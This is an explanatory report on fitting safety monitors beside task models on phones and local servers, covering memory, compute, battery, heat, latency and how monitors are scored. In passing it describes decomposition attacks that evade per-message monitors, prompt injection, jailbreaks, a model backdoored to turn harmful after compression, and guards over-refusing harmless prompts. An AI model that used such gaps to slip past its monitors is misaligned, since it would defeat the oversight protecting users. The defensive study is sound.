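# Safety monitoring on a fixed local compute budget in edge deployments

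## What safety monitoring on local hardware involves

Edge deployment means running an AI system on hardware that the user or an organisation holds, such as a phone, laptop, robot or local server, instead of on a cloud company's machines. The task model does the work the user asked for, and a monitor is any component that checks inputs, outputs or actions for safety. A cloud service can run the monitor on separate machines, but on a phone the monitor shares memory, processor time and battery with the task model, so a check that uses more of these leaves less for the task.

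### Local models and their fixed budget

The most familiar setting is the phone assistant. Apple puts a model with 3 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) on its devices, and on its most capable hardware a 20-billion-parameter model that uses only 1 to 4 billion at a time. Google's equivalent, Gemini Nano, was available on more than 140 million devices by April 2026, according to McCullough's *Gemma 4* (2026). Another setting is the self-hosted chatbot. A clinic, for example, might run an open model on one server in its own building so that staff can ask questions about patient records. Local hardware can also run agents, which are models that operate software by themselves. Microsoft's 7-billion-parameter *Fara-7B* can run on a PC, where it reads screenshots of web pages and clicks, scrolls and types to fill in forms or book travel. Similar agents tap through phone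 apps.

Google's *Overview of the ML Kit GenAI APIs* gives three reasons for running models on the device: the data stay there, the features work without a reliable connection, and calls add nothing to a server bill. *Large Language Model Deployment on Resource-Constrained Edge Devices* (Maliakkal, Makin and colleagues, 2026) adds shorter delay. This is the least certain benefit, because a phone's processor is far slower than a data centre's, and the delay is shorter only if avoiding the network saves more time than the slower processor adds. Privacy matters most where the data are sensitive, and *lm-Meter* (2025) names healthcare, finance and business work with proprietary material.

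Privacy is also a reason to run the monitor locally. In *MobileGrail*, a study of a monitor for phone agents, Zhang, Li and Chen (2026) object that earlier monitors of this type send all screens to a remote server, including those showing payments, messages and medical records. A user who chose a local model to keep those screens private gains little if the monitor sends them to a server.

A cloud provider can add machines to run a heavier monitor, but a phone's owner is limited to the phone's own hardware. *Keyword Matters* (2026) points out that edge devices also lack the steady power and active cooling of a data centre. Memory is often the tightest limit, because a conventional language model needs all its parameters in working memory at once. Apple avoids this with its 20-billion-parameter model by keeping the parameters in flash storage and loading a selection for each prompt. Android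 Authority's *I tested Google’s upcoming Gemini Nano 4* (2026) lists two phone-sized models at 4.2 and 5.9 gigabytes, which suits phones with at least 12 gigabytes of memory. The larger model would take up about half the memory of a 12-gigabyte phone, and the operating system, open apps and any monitor would have to share the rest.

On Android, Google also limits each app to a quota of requests to the shared on-device model and a battery quota over longer periods. Only the app in the foreground may use the model. An app that called the model once to write a reply and again to check it would use two requests from its quota. An agent that works inside other apps probably could not use the shared model as its monitor, since its own app would be in the background. A local server has more capacity and its owner can buy a second one, but its capacity, like a phone's, is fixed from one request to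 the next.

### What a monitor can check and do

Checking the prompt before the task model runs takes the least compute. In *LiteLMGuard*, Nakka, Mondal and colleagues (2025) built a filter for Android phones that classifies each request as answerable or not. It forwards answerable requests to the task model and refuses the rest. Such a filter can't check the task model's reply, so some designs check that as well. *Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4* (Fedorov, Plawiak and colleagues, 2024) describes a guard model, which is a separate model trained to judge whether a prompt, reply or action is safe. This one is small enough for a phone and takes either the prompt alone or the prompt and reply together. Google also uses classifiers on both input and output for its on-device features, according to the Android Developers Blog (2025).

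For an agent, the monitor checks the proposed action. MobileGrail takes in the user's request, the current screen and the agent's next step, and judges whether the action is unsafe and whether to block it before it happens. A probe, by contrast, is a very small classifier that reads the task model's internal activations, the intermediate numbers the model computes to produce its output.

At a minimum, a monitor can allow or block an action. The safety system in Google's Computer Use tool, a cloud service for building agents, can also mark an action as needing confirmation, and the app must then ask the user. This suits payments and messages, which are hard to take back. Fara-7B does something similar without a monitor. Microsoft trained the model itself to stop and ask the user before an irreversible step such as sending an email, so the protection is only as reliable as the model doing the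 task.

A monitor can also warn, by attaching a notice to a reply, or escalate, by passing the case to a monitor that uses more compute. A cascade is a sequence of monitors in which the first checks everything and a later one, which uses more compute, checks only selected cases. The escalation rate is the share of cases the first monitor passes on. None of these verdicts takes effect by itself. In Google's tool, the developer's own code has to halt a blocked action, and on a local device the owner can remove the monitor.

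### Three sources of danger

Microsoft's list of agent risks includes misuse by the user, misbehaviour by the model, and outside threats such as prompt injection and online scams. Zhang and colleagues give nearly the same list for phones. These sources of risk are worth separating because a monitor that works well against one can be useless against another.

A user who seeks harmful output leaves evidence in the conversation, so a monitor that reads prompts and replies has a fair chance of detecting it. The user can make detection harder with a decomposition attack, which splits a harmful goal into requests that each look innocent, so a monitor that checks one message at a time finds nothing to flag. Checking the whole conversation would help, but it takes more memory and time, which are especially limited on local devices.

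In a prompt injection, a third party plants instructions in a web page, an email or an advertisement, and the model follows them as though they came from the user. The user's request is honest, so a prompt filter is right to let it through. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, tested 17 monitor configurations on about 6,200 agent transcripts. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, monitors that judged the content of the conversation scored 0.52 on injection attacks. Monitors that judged the agent's actions scored 0.99 on injection attacks and 0.95 on decomposition attacks.

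The guard models in that comparison had no category for an agent that obeys planted instructions, which put them at a disadvantage. A language model also wrote the agents' later steps and the simulated tool results, and real attacks may be less tidy. Even so, the gap is very large. Pramod and colleagues conclude that a monitor should look at what the agent does, wherever the danger began. That seems right for an agent with tools, but a plain chatbot takes no action except its reply.

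The task model can also do harm with no attacker present. An agent may pay a bill twice, or choose the wrong one of two similar contacts. The monitor has to compare the action with what the user authorised, because nothing in the request or on the screen is hostile. MobileGrail keeps a running record of authorisations and completed operations for this purpose.

Nakka and colleagues found that two models compressed for phones, Phi-2 and RedPajama, gave accurate answers to openly harmful questions without any trickery in the prompt. They also describe an attack, from earlier research, in which someone publishes a model that behaves well at full precision but becomes harmful once a user compresses it. They infer that the monitor must be independent of the task model. This takes up more of a small device's compute, because an independent monitor has to process all the text itself.

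### Where the time and memory go

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During prefill, it reads the whole input in one pass. During decoding, it writes the output one token at a time, with another pass for each token. A guard model usually reads a lot and writes very little, so prefill takes most of its time. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) describes a guard that emits a single token, allow or block, and reports a median delay of 19 to 25 milliseconds on a production serving system. One call in ten took longer than about 57 to 61 milliseconds. The delay of the slowest requests, such as the slowest one in a hundred, is called tail latency, and users notice it more than one would expect from the median.

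Those timings do not apply to phones. Fedorov and colleagues ran their guard on a Motorola Razr's CPU and measured up to 2.5 seconds before the first token, then at least 30 tokens a second. At 30 tokens a second, a five-token verdict takes about a sixth of a second to write, and a 300-token explanation would take ten seconds. Many newer phones and laptops also have a neural processing unit (NPU), a processor built for running neural networks, but the Razr test did not use one.

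Quantization means storing a model's weights in fewer bits to save memory and time. A billion weights take up 2 gigabytes at 16 bits each and half a gigabyte at 4 bits. Fedorov and colleagues reduced their guard model to 440 megabytes, compared with 2.8 gigabytes for the standard version, by quantizing it and removing less important parts of the network. They then recovered some of the lost quality by distillation, which means training a small model to reproduce a larger model's judgments.

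### How to score a monitor

Recall is the share of unsafe cases that a monitor catches. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. Most monitors produce a score and raise an alarm when it exceeds a threshold chosen by the developer. Lowering the threshold catches more unsafe cases but also flags more harmless ones, so neither figure means much without the other.

Precision is the share of alarms that are real. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low if either is low. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen unsafe case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, so it does not depend on a threshold. The 0.52 and 0.99 that Pramod and colleagues reported are AUROC values.

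Calibration is how closely a monitor's stated confidence matches how often it is right. When a well-calibrated monitor gives verdicts with 80% confidence, about 80% of them are correct. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) found the guard models of that time overconfident. Several gave most of their verdicts with 90 to 100% confidence, and even for the better ones the average gap between confidence and accuracy exceeded 10 percentage points. This is a problem for a cascade that escalates doubtful cases, because when nearly every verdict has high confidence, the scores give little basis for choosing which cases to escalate.

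All these scores depend on the monitor's weights and the test data, and hardly at all on the machine. Recall measured in a data centre therefore holds on a phone that runs the same weights at the same precision. It may not hold for inputs that differ in source or style from the monitor's training data.

### Why most alarms are false when danger is rare

Suppose a local assistant receives 10,000 requests, of which 10 are unsafe, and its monitor has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%. It catches 9 of the 10 unsafe requests. It also flags 1% of the 9,990 harmless ones, which is about 100. Of roughly 109 alarms, 9 are real, a precision of about 8%. In general, if p is the share of requests that are unsafe, R the recall and F the false-positive rate, then

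precision = pR / (pR + (1 − p)F).

When p is small, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first unless F is tiny. The table varies only the false-positive rate and holds the 10 unsafe requests and the 90% recall fixed.

| False-positive rate | True alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9 | 10 | 47% |
| 1% | 9 | 100 | 8% |
| 8.4% | 9 | 839 | 1% |

*Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) works through the case in the top row. The bottom row uses the false-positive rate that Fedorov and colleagues measured on English text for their guard model, which is small enough to run on a phone. They tested it on an internal Meta dataset, and everyday requests for recipes and reminders may well set off fewer false alarms than the harmless examples in that dataset did.

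F1 measured on a balanced test set can hide the problem. On 5,000 unsafe and 5,000 harmless requests, the monitor with the 1% false-positive rate would have an F1 of 0.94, but on the 10,000 requests above, its F1 is 0.15. Pramod and colleagues therefore avoid F1 and report recall at a fixed false-positive rate.

AUROC also hides this because it does not change with the share of unsafe cases. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, tested a detector with an AUROC of 0.879 and calculated that it would raise 12.2 false alerts for every true one when 2% of sessions are attacks. Changing only the mix of easy and hard harmless cases moved its precision between 0.039 and 0.117. In the eleven earlier evaluations they audited, attacks or anomalies made up 16 to 86% of the test cases, and none varied that share.

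False alarms are harder to deal with on a personal device. Abbasi and colleagues assume an analyst reviews each alert, but a phone has only its user, who would face about 100 needless interruptions for 9 useful ones. *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) warns that people who receive many false alarms may start to ignore the true ones.

One remedy is to check only high-stakes requests. If all 10 unsafe requests fall among 500 that move money or send out data, and the monitor checks only those 500, it raises about 5 false alarms and 9 true ones. Another remedy is to pass the alarms to the monitor that uses more compute and show the user only those it confirms. That monitor would then handle about 109 requests in 10,000, an escalation rate of 1.1%. The unsafe request that the lighter monitor missed would still go through.

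## Dividing memory, computation and energy between the task and the monitor

A monitor shares memory, processor time and energy with the task model, and any one of these can run out before the others. A guard model that drains little battery may still not fit in memory, so a designer has to check each limit separately.

### Memory

Both models have to fit beside the operating system and the open apps:

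operating system and apps + task model's weights and working memory + guard's weights and working memory ≤ total memory

The weights are easy to predict, at half a gigabyte per billion parameters when stored in 4 bits. Most of the working memory is the key-value cache, which holds intermediate results for the tokens read so far so that the model doesn't have to compute them again. Its size in bytes is

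2 × layers × key-value heads × head size × bytes per number × tokens.

A guard that reads the whole conversation keeps its own key-value cache, so a long conversation takes up memory in both the guard's cache and the task model's. Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model from Alibaba, has 28 layers, 2 key-value heads and a head size of 128, so its cache takes about 29 kilobytes per token at 2 bytes per number. That comes to 59 megabytes for 2,048 tokens, the limit Tummalapalli, Pal and colleagues (2026) set on each of the four devices they tested in *LLM Inference at the Edge*. At the full window of 32,768 tokens, the cache would take 0.94 gigabytes, more than the 0.75 gigabytes the model's weights take at 4 bits.

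Suppose a phone has 8 gigabytes of memory, as the iPhone 16 Pro does, and the operating system and open apps take 5 gigabytes. Assume that the task model and the monitor both use 4-bit weights and that each needs half a gigabyte of working memory. These are round figures for illustration, and real phones will differ.

| Guard model | Memory for the guard | Memory left for the task model | Largest task model that fits |
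|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 3 GB | 5 billion parameters |
| 1 billion parameters | 1 GB | 2 GB | 3 billion parameters |
| 3 billion parameters | 2 GB | 1 GB | 1 billion parameters |

A 4-billion-parameter task model fits on this phone only without a guard. Enlarging the guard from 1 billion to 3 billion parameters means cutting the task model from 3 billion to 1 billion. On a 12-gigabyte phone with the same 5 gigabytes reserved, a 4-billion task model and a 1-billion guard would fit with 3.5 gigabytes to spare.

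How much the task and the monitor compete for memory depends on the phone. Ehsani, Giamattei and colleagues (2026), in *Sustainability Is Not Linear*, ran eight models of 0.5 to 9 billion parameters on the CPU of a Samsung Galaxy S25 Ultra. The largest model wrote the best summaries, but models above about 3 billion parameters were too slow for interactive use. On an expensive phone, someone who picks a 3-billion-parameter model for speed may therefore have memory left for a monitor. In preliminary tests, mid-range and cheap phones could not run the models reliably because they lacked enough memory and cooling.

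Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters for each token, which saves energy but not memory. Ehsani and colleagues tested one with about 7 billion parameters. It used roughly as much energy as an ordinary model with 1 to 2 billion, but all 7 billion parameters had to stay loaded in memory.

A device could also save memory by loading the guard only when there is something to check. *Phase Matters* (2026) measured the start-up time of a 0.5-billion-parameter model on a mobile chip as 536 milliseconds on the NPU and 84 milliseconds on the CPU. On a Raspberry Pi 5 with a Hailo-10H NPU, Tummalapalli and colleagues measured 11.86 seconds to the first token after a cold start, compared with 1.29 seconds once the model was loaded. A guard that checks every request has to stay in memory, so loading on demand makes more sense for a larger guard that runs rarely.

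### Arithmetic

A model performs about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, per parameter for each token it reads or writes. A 4-billion-parameter task model that reads a 1,000-token prompt and writes a 500-token reply therefore performs about 8 billion operations for each of 1,500 tokens, or 12 trillion in total. A 1-billion-parameter guard that reads the prompt and reply once, after the task model has finished, performs about 2 billion operations per token, or 3 trillion in total, which is 25% of the task model's arithmetic.

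If the guard also checks the prompt before the task model starts, it does more computation because it reads the prompt twice. It performs 2 trillion operations on the prompt alone and 3 trillion on the prompt and reply together, for a total of 5 trillion, or about 42% of the task model's arithmetic. If the guard keeps its key-value cache from the prompt check, it only has to read the reply afterward, and the total falls to 25%. However, the cache then occupies memory while the task model writes. Reuse also requires both inputs to begin with the same text, so a guard whose opening instructions differ between prompt checks and reply checks has to process the prompt again.

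A 500-token list of forbidden categories in the guard's instructions would add another trillion operations per check, about 8% of the task model's total. The device can usually avoid this by caching the list too, since it is the same every time.

The rule of two operations per parameter also leaves out attention, the step in which each new token is compared with all the earlier ones. Manohararajah and Thangarasa (2026), in *The Most Efficient Single-Chip Processor for the Next Token*, a paper from the chip company Exstill, give the fuller count for one token:

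multiply-adds = weights used + 2 × layers × attention heads × head size × context length.

For Qwen3-1.7B with about 16,000 tokens of context, attention takes 1.88 billion multiply-adds and the weights take 1.72 billion, so the simple rule of counting only the weights leaves out more than half the work. At 1,500 tokens, attention adds only about 10%.

*Distilling Safe LLM Systems via Soft Prompts for On Device Settings* (Alfarra, Pinneri and colleagues, 2026) reports operation counts for pairs of task and guard models. The guard, Llama Guard 3-1B, added about 2.4 billion operations per token regardless of the task model, which was 39% extra for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and 114% extra for a 1-billion-parameter one. It also increased memory use by 30 to 100%. The guard's share grows as the task model shrinks, which is a problem on phones because they can run only small task models.

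The guard raised the share of the 1-billion model's replies judged safe on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, from 71% to 99%. The judge was a larger model from the same family as the guard, so it may miss the same unsafe replies. With the 3-billion model, the guard also raised refusals of harmless prompts from 27% to 36%.

Alfarra and colleagues propose removing the guard from the device. They train 100 vectors, called soft prompts, that are placed before the user's prompt to make the task model refuse what the guard would have blocked. This adds 9 to 10% to the arithmetic and less than 1% to memory use. On a well-known jailbreak, a prompt written to get around a model's safety training, the share of safe replies from the 3-billion-parameter model rose from 37% to 77%, which left nearly a quarter unsafe. A device that relies on soft prompts also has no separate verdict to log or escalate,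 and no second check if the task model fails.

### Reading is cheaper than writing

Counting operations overstates the burden of a guard that mostly reads. A model must fetch all its weights from memory to write each token, so memory speed limits its writing speed. During prefill, when the model reads its input, it can process many tokens with each fetch. In the example above, the task model's weights take 2 gigabytes at 4 bits, so writing 500 tokens moves about 1,000 gigabytes. The guard's weights take half a gigabyte. If its software reads the 1,500 tokens in chunks of 128, it fetches the weights 12 times and moves 6 gigabytes. Writing a 300-token explanation as well would move another 150 gigabytes.

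*Is Your NPU Ready for LLMs?* (Cai, Tian and colleagues, 2026) measured memory bandwidth on four phones with Qualcomm Snapdragon chips. The CPU and GPU could fetch 57 to 60 gigabytes a second, and the NPU only 39.7. At 58 gigabytes a second, a 2-gigabyte model can generate at most 29 tokens a second. The NPU was the fastest processor at prefill and the CPU was usually the fastest at decoding, which suggests running the guard on the NPU while the task model decodes on the CPU.

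Speed depends as much on the software as on the chip. In one comparison on the NPU, Qualcomm's program processed input at 1,464 tokens a second and the open-source llama.cpp at 115, although the two generated output at nearly the same speed. A developer who picks the slower program could lose more time than a smaller guard would save.

Splitting the work between two processors does not double the capacity, because they share one memory. *Shared Context, Separate Engines* (2026) describes tests on the RK3588, a chip common in small boards. With eight requests in progress, running a model on the CPU and GPU together handled 36% more requests than the GPU alone. The gain grew with longer prompts but shrank with longer replies, because writing a reply made both processors fetch weights repeatedly from the same memory. A guard that reads a lot and writes one word should therefore run fairly well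 alongside a task model that is writing.

Everyday apps only slightly slow a language model running on the same device. In *EnerInfer*, Zou, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran language models alongside nine such apps, and the models kept 89 to 99% of their speed, with a browser slowing them most. But these apps use little memory bandwidth or NPU time, and a guard would compete with the language model for both.

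### Battery and heat

Few published studies appear to measure a guard running beside a task model on one phone. Alfarra et al. ran their task model on a phone with and without soft prompts, but for the guard and task model together they counted only operations and memory. Cai et al., Zou et al., Tummalapalli et al. and Ehsani et al. all measured task models without a guard. The combined energy use of a guard and task model therefore has to be estimated.

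Zou and colleagues found that prefill (reading tokens) is 15 to 25 times faster than decoding (writing them). If it is 20 times faster, both phases draw the same power, and the guard uses a quarter of the task model's energy per token, then the guard uses as much energy to read 1,500 tokens as the task model uses to write about 19. The task model writes a 500-token reply, and reading the prompt takes it as much energy as writing another 50 tokens. The guard would therefore add 3 to 4% to the energy of the exchange, far less than the 25% it adds to the arithmetic. With slow prefill software, where reading is only about 5 times faster than writing, it would add about 11%. These are rough estimates, and direct measurement could change them considerably.

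The task model alone uses substantial energy. *MNN-AECS* (2025) reports that a phone draws up to 8 to 10 watts in total during language model inference, enough to empty a typical 5,000-milliampere-hour battery in about two hours. On the Galaxy S25 Ultra, Ehsani and colleagues measured about 50 joules for a summary of up to 100 tokens from a 0.5-billion-parameter model and over 300 joules from a 9-billion-parameter model. Of the two 4-bit formats they compared, the one that took less memory used slightly more energy because the processor had to reconstruct the weights during inference. A guard that takes less memory therefore doesn't necessarily use less energy.

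Heat limits a device before its battery runs out. Tummalapalli and colleagues had each device generate 20 long replies in a row with Qwen2.5-1.5B, pausing one second between them.

| Device | Writing speed, peak to sustained (tokens per second) | Energy per token | What the energy figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| iPhone 16 Pro | 40.5 to 23.7 | Not available | Not available |
| Samsung Galaxy S24 Ultra | 12.2 to 10.4 | 143 mJ | Phone battery, display off |
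| Laptop with Nvidia RTX 4050, on battery | About 132 throughout | 297 mJ | GPU only |
| Raspberry Pi 5 with Hailo-10H | 6.9 throughout | 271 mJ | Whole system |

The energy figures cover different parts of each device, so they cannot be used to rank the devices. A designer should budget for the sustained speed, because the iPhone lost 41.5% of its peak speed. The Samsung phone kept more of its speed, but only with its display off and with software settings that limited heat. Under those settings it took 91 seconds to read a 258-token prompt, which is too slow for a guard to be useful. The researchers attribute the delay more to the software than to the chip.

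Running at full speed can also make a phone uncomfortable to hold. Zou and colleagues found that the shell could pass 42°C, the usual comfort limit, in 100 seconds and 45°C in 200. Slowing the NPU and memory cut their power use by 44% in a text-polishing task, and the model still produced more than 10 tokens a second, about twice the speed at which people read. A designer could use the saved power to run a monitor, but the saving comes only while the model is generating text. Zou and colleagues keep the chip at full speed during prefill, when the model processes its input, because any slowdown there delays the start of the reply, and most of a guard model's work is prefill.

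Moving the guard to another processor does not avoid the heat limit. *ThermE* (Lu, Wang and Liu, 2026) tested an Nvidia Jetson AGX Orin, a computer for robots and vehicles whose CPU, GPU and memory share one heat sink. When only the GPU was working, each degree it gained warmed the CPU by 0.86 degrees. When an 8-billion-parameter model ran continuously in a chamber at 48°C, the board began slowing itself down after 22 minutes. After 45 minutes, the wait for the first token was 2.4 times as long as before, while the time per later token had risen by only 11%. If that pattern holds on other hardware, overheating will slow a guard more than it slows the task model. A phone on a desk is in much cooler air than the test chamber's, but it has no fan.

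### Why one user's device cannot spread the cost

A cloud service uses fewer resources per token by batching, or processing several users' requests together. At each step, the processor fetches the weights once and uses them to generate one token for every user in the batch. A phone usually serves a single conversation, so it has to fetch all the weights for each token. It can't batch the task model with the guard either, because they have different weights.

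Manohararajah and Thangarasa measured how much energy batching saves on an Nvidia B300, a data-centre GPU. Running Qwen3-1.7B with about 16,000 tokens of context, the GPU used 994 millijoules per token with one user and 347 with sixteen. With sixteen users, each waited about three times as long for a token, 6.35 milliseconds instead of 2.15. Manohararajah and Thangarasa estimate that arithmetic used less than 0.1% of the energy in the single-user case, and that most of the rest went to moving data and to the overhead of general-purpose hardware and software.

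Exstill has a commercial reason to make GPUs look wasteful, because it is designing a rival chip. It has not yet built that chip, and its figures for it are estimates. The GPU figures are measurements, but none of them applies to a phone, since the B300 drew 461 watts even with one user. The reason for the saving does apply, because a device with one user has to fetch the weights for every token it writes and cannot spread that fetch across several users.

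Some local hardware can batch requests. A clinic's server with sixteen staff members online could do this, and a guard on that server could check several conversations in one pass. Prefill gives a single user much the same benefit, since all the tokens of a prompt share each fetch of the model's weights. This is another reason to prefer guards that read a conversation and give a one-word verdict. A probe avoids the extra fetch almost entirely, because it uses activations that the task model has already computed.

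### Choosing defences when memory is scarce

A designer with a fixed amount of memory has to choose which defences to fit in it. In *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, Luo and Han (2026) compared combinations drawn from 15 defences. They first ran 19 jailbreak attacks on undefended models and picked five representative ones, then tested the more promising defences against those five. Where several guards check the same text, each of them reads it and any one can block the request, so despite the paper's name, the combinations are not cascades in which a light monitor selects cases for a heavier one.

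They score each combination by how much it lowers the attacks' success rate and how much it harms ordinary replies. They estimate memory use by adding up the parameters of all the models in the combination, and measure added delay as the change in average response time for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on an Nvidia H100, a data-centre GPU. The table shows their choices for three priorities, along with the smallest model they tested on its own. The memory figures are calculated at 4 bits per parameter and exclude working memory.

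| Priority | Defences | Total parameters | Weights at 4 bits | Fall in attack success | Added delay on the H100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security | Five guard models and a safety reminder added to the prompt | 43.1 billion | 21.6 GB | 97.4% | 2.16 s |
| Quality of replies | Four guard models | 35.1 billion | 17.6 GB | 94.6% | 0.48 s |
| Scarce memory | Prompt Guard 2 and WildGuard | 7.1 billion | 3.5 GB | 86.7% | −0.02 s |
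| Smallest model alone | Prompt Guard 2 | 0.086 billion | 0.04 GB | 54.0% | Not reported |

When memory is scarce, Luo and Han choose two guards that check only the prompt. Delay falls slightly, probably because the task model writes nothing when a guard blocks a request. These delays can't be used to predict delays on a phone, where the same guards would run far more slowly. The falls in attack success depend on the task model rather than the machine, and they are averages for two older models, Vicuna and GPT-3.5. On two newer models, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the memory-saving pair of guards cut attack success by 90.4% and 84.8%, and wrongly blocked 1.2% of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones.

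"Scarce" here means scarce by server standards. The pair's 3.5 gigabytes of weights would exceed the 3 gigabytes available on the 8-gigabyte phone in the earlier example, even with no task model loaded. Prompt Guard 2 alone would fit easily, but it stops far fewer attacks. Adding a safety reminder to the prompt requires no extra model, and on its own it lowered attack success by 18.1%.

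## When the check runs and how long it may take

A monitor that fits in a device's memory still takes time to run. Suppose the task model takes P seconds to read the prompt and W seconds to write the reply, and the guard takes G seconds for one check. Without a guard, the first words appear after P seconds and the reply is complete after P + W seconds. The timing of the check changes both figures and determines which harmful output can be released before the guard finishes.

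### Before the task model starts, or alongside it

The simplest arrangement checks the prompt first and starts the task model only if the guard allows it. The delays add:

first words = G + P

complete reply = G + P + W

If a check blocks a prompt, the task model does no work on it. But a prompt check misses harm that appears only later, such as a dangerous reply to an innocent-looking question or an instruction planted in a web page the agent has not opened yet.

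The guard can also run alongside the task model. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a guard that receives the user's prompt at the same moment as the task model does. Only the longer delay then counts:

first words = max(G, P)

complete reply = max(G, P + W)

If the guard checks the prompt while the task model runs, the device needs to hold back the output until the verdict arrives. Otherwise the user can read the start of a harmful reply, or an agent can act, before the guard finishes. Like any prompt check, this one misses harms that appear later. When the guard blocks a prompt, the task model's work up to that point is wasted.

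The formula also assumes that neither model slows the other. That is roughly true if the guard runs on the NPU and the task model on the CPU, although they still share memory bandwidth. If both need the same processor, they run one after the other, and the wait for the first words goes back to G + P.

Min, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *HE-Guardrail*, give an extreme example of a guard that adds no delay but uses a lot of hardware. Their server runs an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on encrypted prompts that it can't read, and the guard also works on encrypted data. On two Nvidia H200 data-centre GPUs, the guard added no delay because its verdict was ready long before the task model had written its 200 tokens. Llama Guard, run separately, took up about 140 gigabytes of memory on the second GPU. Packing both models into the same encrypted data removed the extra memory but cut the number of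 requests the server could handle at once from sixteen to eight. Encryption makes these figures far higher than an ordinary guard would need. But a phone has no second GPU, so running a guard alongside the task model will usually add some delay.

### While the reply streams

Most assistants show text as the task model writes it. *PGuard* (2026) makes the basic objection that checking such a reply only at the end cannot undo what the user has already read.

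Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SentGuard*, check the reply in pieces of about ten tokens, each ending at a punctuation mark. A buffer holds each piece until a 4-billion-parameter guard has approved the reply so far, and the task model writes the next piece in the meantime. For a reply of N tokens in M pieces, written at v tokens a second, they compare three schedules:

one check at the end = N/v + G

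pause for every check = N/v + M × G

overlapped checks = N/v + (M − 1) × max(0, G − N/(M × v)) + G

The middle term of the last formula is how much longer a check takes than writing the next piece. If the check finishes first, this term is zero and only the final check adds delay.

In their example, a 160-token reply has 16 pieces and each check takes 36 milliseconds. Pausing for every check adds 576 milliseconds. Running the checks while the model keeps writing adds only 36 milliseconds at writing speeds up to 160 tokens a second, the same as a single check at the end. At 320 tokens a second, the guard falls slightly behind and the added delay is about 100 milliseconds.

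These are calculations on replayed text. Yu and colleagues trained the guard on an Nvidia A800, a data-centre GPU, but do not say which machine they used to measure the 36 milliseconds, so the figure can't be applied to a phone. Their formula also ignores competition between the two models for computing resources. On a device that runs the models in turn on one processor, each check pauses text generation and the delay is M × G again.

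*From Judgment to Interference* (2025) points out that an ordinary guard checking partial replies also has to encode the same text again at every step. For the 16-piece reply, it reads 10 tokens, then 20, and so on up to 160, a total of 1,360 tokens instead of 160. Keeping the guard's key-value cache between checks avoids this but uses more memory.

More checks also mean more chances of a false alarm. If each check wrongly flagged 1% of harmless text and the errors were independent, 16 checks would flag about 15% of harmless replies. Real errors are not independent, since each check rereads earlier text, but the effect can still be severe for guards designed for complete replies. On Yu and colleagues' own test set, the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 flagged 59% of safe replies at some point. SentGuard, which was trained on partial replies, averaged 7.4% across five test sets.

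SentGuard caught 90.5% of unsafe replies within the first two pieces. For the rest, at least two pieces had already reached the user before any alarm. A guard can also check every token, as the streaming version of Qwen3Guard does, but it then has even less text to judge from. *FreoStream* (2026) attributes two kinds of error to the missing later text: refusals of harmless replies on sensitive subjects and missed jailbreaks.

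### After the reply, or before each action

Checking the finished reply gives the guard the most context. If the device holds the reply until the check finishes, the user sees nothing for P + W + G seconds, and harmful text gets through only if the guard misclassifies it. If the device shows the text as it is generated, the first words still appear after P seconds, but the user can see an entire harmful reply before the check finishes.

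The table compares the placements on an imaginary local device. The task model reads the prompt in 1 second and writes 160 tokens at 10 tokens a second, and each check takes 0.6 seconds whatever it reads.

| Placement | First words appear | Reply complete |
|---|---|---|
| No guard | 1.0 s | 17.0 s |
| Before the task model | 1.6 s | 17.6 s |
| Alongside, on separate processors | 1.0 s | 17.0 s |
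| Alongside, taking turns on one processor | 1.6 s | 17.6 s |
| In 16 pieces, on separate processors | 2.6 s | 17.6 s |
| In 16 pieces, taking turns on one processor | 2.6 s | 26.6 s |
| After the reply, which the device holds back | 17.6 s | 17.6 s |

On slow hardware, holding back the reply is the worst choice for the user, who sees nothing for 17.6 seconds. Checking it in pieces shows the first words 15 seconds sooner, but if the models share one processor, the full reply takes 50% longer than it would with no guard.

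For an agent, the check has to come before each action. Microsoft (2026) describes this arrangement in Copilot Studio, its cloud service for building agents. Before any tool runs, the service sends the planned call and its context to a security monitor, which allows or blocks the call. The checks add K × G to a run of K actions, so with the 0.6-second guard, 20 actions take 12 seconds longer. The agent has little other work to do during a check, because it usually needs the result of one action before it can choose the next.

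Checking actions can stop a payment before the money moves, but it doesn't catch harmful text in the final reply, and a series of harmless-looking steps may still add up to something harmful. *Persona Guardrail*, Uber's guard for customer-facing agents, checks the user's request and the agent's final reply before passing them on, but not the actions in between. An agent could therefore make an unauthorised payment and have only its message about the payment blocked.

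### Short verdicts and written reasoning

The time for one check has two parts:

G = new input tokens / reading speed + output tokens / writing speed

A guard that outputs a one-token verdict spends almost all its time on prefill, so the way to save time is to process less input. In Uber's traffic, a fixed preamble of instructions and policy makes up about 93% of the guard's input tokens. The server caches the processed preamble, so the guard has to process only about 70 new tokens of a 1,000-token input.

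If the monitor writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict, generating text takes up most of the check. At the speeds Fedorov and colleagues measured on the Motorola Razr, 200 tokens of reasoning could add as much as 6.7 seconds and more than triple the length of the check. The delay would recur at every action an agent takes.

SentGuard writes its verdict first and its evidence afterwards, within a limit of 64 tokens, so the software can act on the verdict as soon as it appears. Writing the evidence still uses the processor, but it doesn't delay that action. With a guard that reasons before giving its verdict, the software has to wait for the reasoning to finish. The reasoning may make the verdict more accurate, so this kind of guard is better suited to a few difficult cases than to checking everything.

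### Latency budgets and slow calls

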